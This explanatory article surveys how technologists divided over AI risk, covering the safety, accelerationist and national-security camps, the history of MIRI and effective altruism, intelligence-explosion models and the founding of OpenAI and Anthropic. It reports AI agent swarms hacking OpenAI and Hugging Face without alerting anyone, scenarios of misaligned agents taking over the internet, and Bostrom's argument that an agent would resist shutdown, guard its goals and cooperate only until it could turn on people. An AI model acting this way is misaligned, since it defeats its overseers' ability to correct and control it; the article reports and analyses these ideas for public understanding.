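# Accelerationists, effective altruists and national-security advocates: how technologists divided over AI

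## What the dispute is about and who takes part

The people who build, fund and regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is, how fast anyone should develop it and who should control it. Among American technologists, the argument centers on three positions. People in the safety camp want to constrain AI development because they think it could end in catastrophe. Accelerationists think faster development does more good than harm and that restraint is the greater danger. National-security advocates judge AI policy first by its effect on American power, above all against China. These names are shorthand for informal camps, and several of the best-known people in the dispute belong in two.

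A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the best known of them, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. These models write software and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, without alerting any human. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, also cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI as surpassing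 human capabilities "in domain after domain". The models have also begun to help build their successors. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" (SI) as its name for all AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future.

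Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and part of it gives priority to existential risk. Longtermism, the view that affecting the far future is a key moral priority, grew out of EA. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes a related online community, the rationalists, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and shares many members and ideas with EA. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, gave the accelerationist camp its name and a theory drawn from physics. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish guide to these groups, describes the name "effective accelerationism" as a deliberate parody of effective altruism.

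### How likely a catastrophe is, and how soon

People in the dispute use "catastrophe" for different events. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei lists the loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Yudkowsky uses the word to mean the death of everyone.

The quoted percentages are therefore hard to compare. Amodei once put the chance of AI development ending very badly at 25 percent, according to a profile published in Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Musk's figure is 10 to 20 percent, but sources differ on which outcome it refers to. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a reprint of a New York Times guide from September 2026, gives it as the chance of AI "going bad". The policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025)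 quotes Musk as giving the same odds for AI "killing everyone". These are all personal judgements, and Amodei now objects to treating the risk as a throw of dice. He argues that its size depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees no risk that AI will kill humanity. He considers the idea a category error because AI is only mathematics and code running on computers. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with two scientists who warn of the danger, but he has spent years calling their warnings overblown (Africanews, *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

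Estimates of timing depend on the kind of disaster. Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would fall far short of extinction. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes how superintelligent AI could cause human extinction by the mid-2030s.

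### Whether delay or haste costs more

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can still oppose slowing it down, because a delay helps only if people can use the time well. Amodei took this view of the pause proposals that circulated in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he thought studying them for alignment risks would be like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that today's models are worth studying, and that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He asks for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work keeps up, without halting development.

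Accelerationists believe that any slowing of progress leads to deaths that technology would have prevented, according to Xataka's summary of their view. Amodei accepts that delay can have this effect. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He and the accelerationists therefore disagree about how much a slower pace would save and how much it would forfeit, and no one has measured either. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that members of the Trump administration fear ceding ground to China and that a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI companies have lifted.

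### Who should decide

AI companies currently decide most of what happens at the frontier. Amodei wants binding law, and in June 2026 he proposed that governments regulate frontier models as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. He also wants each company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with lasting, employee-like access, and has committed Anthropic to doing so.

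Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, argues that no company should ask the government for more regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants to spread AI widely because he thinks the real danger is its concentration in a few firms. David Sacks, a venture investor who was the White House's chief AI official, prefers light federal rules to a growing number of state laws. The legal means for this is preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject.

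The dispute is partly about motives. Accelerationists accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it regulates, for instance by keeping out rivals. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies could not afford to comply with safety rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei called the charge that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie". His critics have financial interests too. Huang sells more chips if companies keep building AI, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that would have to obey any new rules.

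International bodies are the hardest candidates to judge because a treaty needs something that inspectors can check. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but not underground tests, which other states could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. This is a bigger problem for satellites and distant sensors than for evaluators who already work inside the building, though a government would have to let them in.

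### What China's progress implies

"Whoever wins AI, wins," President Donald Trump said in September 2026, and many in the national-security camp agree but differ on method. Hausenloy separates hawks who want to speed up American AI development, by removing rules and easing construction, from hawks who would rather hold China back through export controls and secrecy. He argues that which course an official favours depends on how dangerous that official thinks AI itself is, because beating Beijing to a system that nobody can control is no victory. At the far end of his spectrum, the United States would restrain its own work on superintelligence in return for a verifiable agreement.

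A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, puts the problem as a game between a leader and a laggard. As The New Indian Express explains it, the outcome turns on four quantities:

- the gap in capability between the two players
- the advantage that goes to the winner
- the cost of losing control, which may exceed the value of winning
- uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all

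In the model, both players race for some values and both pause for others. For some, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. For the rest, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is the situation Amodei assumes when he asks America to slow down while denying China advanced chips. In the model, that situation ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chips are cut off. Trump's remark, taken literally, sets the winner's advantage to its maximum, the value that leaves the least room for an agreement. The model has only two players and cannot be used to find out what Beijing believes, but it does show that the China question cannot be settled without considering how likely a catastrophe is.

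### Who stands where

The table is based on Business Standard except where it cites another source or draws on Amodei's own essays. The second column lists any reported views each person has on the questions above, in the same order.

| Person and role | Position | Change of position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | Grave risks, some of them near; slow the gains without halting; binding law and embedded evaluators; keep advanced chips from China while seeking agreements with it | Thought a pause made little sense in 2023; called for a slower pace in September 2026 |
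| Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI | Signed a statement on extinction risk; now agrees on a slower pace; will admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto | Favoured regulating powerful models in 2023; by mid-2025 expected gradual, manageable change; shifted back after the Hugging Face attack |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of xAI, SpaceX and Tesla | Risk of 10 to 20 percent; AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons; regulation before it is too late | Signed the 2023 letter for a six-month pause, then founded xAI and spent heavily to elect Trump; wrote in September 2026 that "Dario is right" |
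| Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind | Compares the stakes to climate change; supports Amodei's plan but wants its details worked out; "smart regulation" | None reported |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Concentrated control is the real danger; broad access protects; rules that slow US releases hand China the lead | Has hinted that Meta could keep its strongest future systems closed |
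| Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta | Superintelligence the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb; national-security deterrence | None reported |
| Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia | Against a slowdown; against companies asking for more regulation; has clashed with Amodei over chip export controls | None reported |
| David Sacks, adviser to Trump and former White House AI official | Dismisses safety demands as fearmongering; light federal rules in place of many state laws | None reported |
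| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | Lists "existential risk" among the enemies of progress; speed up; likens AI regulation to Prohibition | None reported |
| Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analytics company Palantir | One of four chief executives who, according to 凤凰网, have criticised Amodei; their complaints include excessive pessimism and excessive power | Has also praised Amodei as one of the "great legends in tech and business" |
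| Peter Thiel, venture investor | Africanews describes the leading accelerationist investors as aligned with him personally and philosophically | DeepMind's first investor, whom the company met, Xataka reports, at a conference in Yudkowsky's circle |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity; in 2023 proposed bombing illegal data centres, according to Xataka | None; he has argued this for two decades |

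Both sides also spend on elections. Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Anthropic has funded the opposing side.

Two groups outside the three camps also take part. Critics of AI's present harms say that talk of extinction distracts from biased systems, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. One of them is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the problems of language models. On the populist right, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson object to job losses, to the power of technology companies and to what AI may do to religious and social tradition. This puts them at odds with the accelerationists in Trump's coalition.

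### The trouble with the labels

Opponents often apply the labels. "Doomer" is an insult, and Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him one. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also complained that some of the least sensible people speaking about AI risk had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction.

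The same has happened to the label "effective altruist". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report on a memo they obtained that circulated in the White House in September 2026. In it, a political adviser to Trump names Amodei among the people who built the EA network. Anthropic answers, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, that he has repeatedly said he does not identify as part of the EA community. Torres (2026), who is not a Trump ally and regards EA as a dangerous cult, also makes the connection, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The denial and the accusation can both contain some truth. Amodei once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of EA's best-known charity evaluator, who later married Amodei's sister Daniela and now works at Anthropic.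 Those ties show where some of Amodei's ideas and colleagues came from, but not that he takes his positions from a movement that has no leader and does not speak with one voice.

Writers put the same people in different camps. Texas Public Radio's guide lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, while Xataka's lists him as a rationalist. In 2025 Hausenloy counted Amodei as an ally of the national-security hawks because Amodei supported export controls. A year later the New York Times put Amodei at the head of those who want to slow AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger in the safety camp, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei is still racing to superintelligence with safeguards that fall well short.

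The movement's leaders object to equating EA with fear of AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but for many years far more of the money has gone to global health and development.

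## The case for fearing advanced AI and the rise of effective altruism, 2000 to 2015

The fear that AI could wipe out humanity is older than effective altruism, and some of the first people to organise around it had first set out to build superintelligence as fast as they could. They came from the transhumanist scene of the 1990s, whose members hoped technology would free people from biological limits, including ageing and death. Many of them talked on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian group. Max More, a leading Extropian, recalls in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who became the best-known philosopher of AI risk, both took part.

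### How Yudkowsky's institute changed its mind

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, joined Brian and Sabine Atkins in founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2024), its original goal was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The founders did think about safety. Their tax filings gave the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and in 2001 Yudkowsky described how to design one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. But he treated friendliness as a precaution, as he did not yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into something as pointless as paperclips.

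He dates the change to 2002 and describes it in two essays collected on Read the Sequences. In one, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he credits a science fiction story he never finished, about a physical device that forced the future into a narrow set of outcomes without using a mind. He saw that natural selection and human intelligence also narrow the future, and he began to think of intelligence as an engine that steers toward a goal, whose power does not make that goal good. He then re-examined his 1997 AI design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity, converting everything it could reach into generic tools such as computers with no programs to run.

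*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed despite the risk of a fundamental mistake. He came to think that a clever argument gave no protection if the mistake was real, and that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. His institute, now called MIRI, turned to the alignment problem around 2003. It now calls for all AI development to stop until someone solves that problem.

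Yudkowsky had changed his mind about a concept. No experiment prompted this, and in 2002 no machine existed on which to run one. For years the case for fearing AI remained a philosophical argument that critics could challenge only by disputing its premises.

The institute still attracted donors and an audience. The investor Peter Thiel, whom journalists now group with the accelerationists, matched $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005 to 2006 and joined its board of advisers. An annual conference, the Singularity Summit, began at Stanford in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, the discussion site where the rationalists gathered. Several of the institute's larger donors first heard of it through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

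### The intelligence explosion

The oldest part of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

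Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that people who quote the famous passage usually drop both that opening and the proviso about docility. Like Yudkowsky, Good later came to fear the machine he had wanted built. Barrat obtained autobiographical notes from 1998, when Good was 82, in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines from taking over.

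Good's reasoning leaves open how fast the process would run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equations that later writers have used. If A stands for the capability of an AI system, the usual model is:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The rate of improvement depends on the present level. If r is 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain each year. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Proponents claim only that the curve could fit a long stretch of progress before progress reaches some limit.

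Economists have a reason to expect a low r, which is that each discovery makes the next one harder to find. They often model research like this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress cannot stay exponential. When AI systems do the research, a more efficient system lets the same chips do more of it, so L equals C × A, where C is computing power. This raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, meaning that extra researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away, the exponent exceeds 1 and an explosion follows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a threshold of the same type in a model that treats the returns from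 more efficient AI and from more capable AI separately.

Ord thinks such models make a vertical climb look too easy. Building each new system takes time, and unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, growth cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large each improvement is. Some curves grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming vertical. But the dangers he lists do not require a vertical climb. Self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, and a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

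Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model of the steepest kind of growth, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. The philosopher Thorstad, who reports these figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), objects that rapid growth seldom lasts. A famous 1960 model of world population predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, whereas the United Nations has since projected a plateau of about 11 billion. He also gathers evidence that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research.

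The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can have huge effects, as when Turing's modest edge over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one such case is not evidence of sustained growth, according to a forum post summarizing his paper.

His figures on drugs and chips show that β is above zero, which the models of self-improvement already assume. They cannot settle whether β exceeds λ in AI research, because success in those industries did not automatically increase the number of researchers. His point about the burden of proof is stronger, since Good's argument contains no estimate of either quantity.

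Computing power may also set a limit. In the equation above, more AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Sceptics described in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) think this substitution eventually fails, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power. Extra researchers without extra chips would then add little.

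*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that every test of self-improvement had produced modest gains for a round or two and then a plateau. That objection is partly out of date, because by August 2026 Ord could point to AI systems that help write the code for new systems and run experiments to improve them. These are cases of partial automation, which show that the feedback loop exists but not that r is above 1.

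### Why intelligence would not bring good intentions

A very capable machine threatens people only if it pursues the wrong goals. Bostrom (2012) made two claims about this in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the "orthogonality thesis", is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A superintelligent system could therefore have no aim except to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate the digits of pi.

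Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system might not recognise what is right and act on it, contrary to what Yudkowsky assumed in 2000. He draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument does not depend on it. Even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, he argues, a system could plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still plan flawlessly.

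This defence works partly by definition, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only planning. Thorstad mentions that rising general intelligence might improve a system's moral reasoning, which would count against the thesis if the system also had suitable moral motivation. But whether it would have that motivation is the question in dispute.

A more serious limit is that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) observes that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on the idea that someone could program final goals stable and strong enough to override everything else. Bostrom adds that a machine devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. He wrote this before companies trained AI models on vast amounts of human writing, and his guess is weaker for those models.

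His other claim, the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would pursue them. He discusses five:

- survival, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still running, which gives it a reason to resist a shutdown
- keeping its present goals, because a future self with other goals would not carry them out
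- greater intelligence, which improves its decisions
- better technology, which gets more out of the same materials
- more resources, which serve nearly any project

Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips and, after making them, could go on gathering resources to recheck the count. An agent whose goal was to calculate pi would likewise have reason to acquire as much as it could and to remove anything that might interfere, including people, whose bodies and surroundings are also resources. Good behaviour would offer little reassurance, because the agent might cooperate only as long as that served its goal and then turn on people.

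Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals to win a partner's trust, or decline resources that take more to acquire than they yield. Rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways he says nobody fully understands. His case for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a single system with no serious rival, and an intelligence explosion is the most obvious way for one system to get so far ahead. If capabilities grow slowly or spread widely, the argument is much weaker.

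Some of Yudkowsky's old companions reject his conclusion. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a recent debate between him, More and two other transhumanists. His opponents argue that several layers of imperfect safeguards would be enough, and that failing to build AI also carries an existential risk.

### What a second of delay costs

None of this shows how much a person should give up to reduce the danger. Bostrom (2003) gave an answer in *Astronomical Waste*, starting from an argument for haste. If humanity could one day settle the stars, every year of delay wastes energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

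His estimate starts from the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and has roughly 10¹³ stars. He assumes that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at once. If each life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he instead assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

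These numbers alone would make faster technology the best cause, but extinction would cancel the settled future, while delay would only postpone it. Suppose that future would last T years. A delay of d years loses at most d of them, while cutting the risk of extinction by a probability p adds p × T years on average, so the two balance when d equals p × T. If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, d is ten million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom puts the acceptable delay for a one-point reduction in risk at over ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so he concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should give reducing existential risk priority over everything else.

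The result depends mainly on the assumption that merely possible people count, so that a happy life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Bostrom also assumes that well-being adds up across people without limit, that later lives matter as much as present ones and that most future lives would be worth living. He shows that the conclusion still holds if some of these assumptions are relaxed, for example by discounting the future moderately.

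Bostrom's arithmetic also depends on the danger eventually passing. If humanity faced a 1 percent chance of extinction in every century forever, its expected future would be about 10,000 years. Removing one percentage point of risk once would then justify a delay of about a century, a hundred thousand times shorter than his figure.

Bostrom considers the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway count morally. On this view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He considers that loss similar in scale to world poverty or disease, so preventing it is very important but no longer overriding. If some of those people could live to enjoy a future in which humanity has settled space, speed matters to them as well as safety. Accelerationists later emphasized the harm that delay does to people already alive.

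Bostrom's title refers to delay, but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands at all. In that sense, astronomical waste became one of the standard arguments for longtermism.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism began with a concern for present-day poverty. La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* traces it to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for people in distant countries, because distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to create GiveWell, which assessed how much good charities did, whereas existing ratings dealt with overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers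 William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who now studies intelligence explosions, launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 percent of their income to fight global poverty.

Rich donors followed, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Moskovitz gave through Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher quoted in La Opinión, thinks the movement's reliance on data made it easier to sell to people who already use data to make decisions, which helps explain its following among engineers and on Wall Street.

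Longtermists extended Singer's reasoning from distance in space to distance in time, which requires a premise he did not use. The drowning child already exists, but most of the people in Bostrom's sums will exist only if someone's choices bring them about. A donor who accepts the premise and looks for the most good per dollar can easily end up funding work to prevent extinction. Thorstad tries to block this conclusion without settling the philosophical question. In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said he prefers to combine many ordinary objections that most people can accept.

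GiveWell's first discussions about the danger of AI went badly for Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky talked to its staff in February 2011. That spring he corresponded about its work with Tallinn, who had just offered, with another donor, to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the institute. Dario Amodei, a decade before he co-founded Anthropic, sat in on Karnofsky and Tallinn's first phone call. In May 2012, according to Timelines, Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute to GiveWell's donors.

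Open Philanthropy nevertheless later funded MIRI, giving it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $900,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $670,000. MIRI was one recipient among many. Donors linked to effective altruism also supported research at OpenAI and helped to finance the start of Anthropic. Thorstad believes that the idea of an intelligence explosion helped to move giving away from global health towards longtermist causes. Global health received larger sums, but this does not contradict him, because its share could fall while it still received more.

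The most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an early investor in Anthropic and, by several accounts, got to know Elon Musk through MacAskill. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and in 2024 a US court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. La Opinión calls the affair a hard blow to the movement's reputation. The collapse also ended the FTX Future Fund, through which he had paid for longtermist projects, including AI safety work.

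Critics saw the scandal as a problem with effective altruism as well as one man's crime. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the writer Molly White argues that a doctrine of maximising good can justify almost any means of raising money, including fraud. She points out that prominent effective altruists also justified spending £15 million on a manor house in Oxford for conferences, but concedes that some members give away much of their income and live modestly. Opponents of the safety camp could cite Bankman-Fried whenever effective altruists asked for trust, although his conviction is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

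## Companies founded to build AI safely, 2015 to 2022

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Tech Emails, an archive of business correspondence, includes the message among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

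Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody should go ahead without knowing the result would be safe. Altman assumed that someone would go ahead regardless, so a careful person who stayed out would only leave the work to less careful people. His argument depends on correctly predicting what others will do, and the people who accepted it have helped make the prediction come true. Altman and Musk started OpenAI to rival Google. Seven of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk launched xAI, which he called "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

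### OpenAI's charter and its need for money

Google bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's laboratory, in 2014. Musk worried about what Hassabis might do with it, and colleagues at OpenAI later told him in an email that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

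OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) listed Musk, Altman, Thiel and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn among its backers. The founders argued that freedom from investors would let them concentrate on doing good. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted them that day as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of the statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) no longer has the word "safely". Wide distribution guards against a dictator but not against a system that nobody can control, which was the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described.

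In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

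The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival deserved help and how close it was to success. Any company has reasons to decide that its rivals fall short on both counts, and two companies that each trust themselves more than the other would both keep competing.

The nonprofit struggled early to raise enough money. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, according to emails that OpenAI released during Musk's lawsuit against it (Fortune, 2024). Musk told them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. Musk wrote in one email that the project needed billions a year "immediately or forget it". He left the board in 2018 after his colleagues turned down his offer to lead OpenAI, according to earlier reporting recounted by Fortune (2023).

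In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while serving its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

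OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the charter promise and the cap on returns as safeguards against reckless racing. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI left the promise out of the principles it issued in April 2026. Earlier that month, Altman had repeated the 2015 argument without the offer to step aside. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring.

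Critics also point to the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces it to the 2024 version, which says only that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the 2018 charter states the mission in nearly the same words, so the shorter statement is weaker evidence that OpenAI's views changed than the lost promise is.

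### The departure of Anthropic's founders

The seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had quit OpenAI in 2020. In a friendly announcement that December, OpenAI credited Dario Amodei with sharing its goal of responsible AI and said he planned a project with less product development and more research. He has since denied that he left because of the Microsoft deal or because OpenAI was selling access to its models. He told an interviewer in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

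Neither account includes a specific accusation of unsafe conduct by OpenAI, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the split was about safety and how much was about who would be in charge. The forecast of less product development did not hold for long. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

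In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that he entered the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was working on its risks and asking himself whether he should be in the field at all. He stayed, reasoning that if several groups were going to build powerful AI, a more careful one could lower the danger for everybody.

Some of Anthropic's first funding came from people close to effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed Yudkowsky's institute, was among the earliest investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX held roughly 8 percent, which its bankruptcy estate sold in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Both men could expect a profit from these investments, unlike from donations.

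### How a race to the top should work

Amodei calls his strategy the "Race to the Top" and describes its recruiting part most fully. In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and a sought-after engineer chooses Anthropic over its rivals for that reason. Amodei then asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes its safety techniques for others to copy and its risk analyses for the public to use.

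He judges the strategy by whether Anthropic's existence lowers total risk, and denies that the strategy means building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He says it works best for the leading company but concedes that a leader also accelerates the field.

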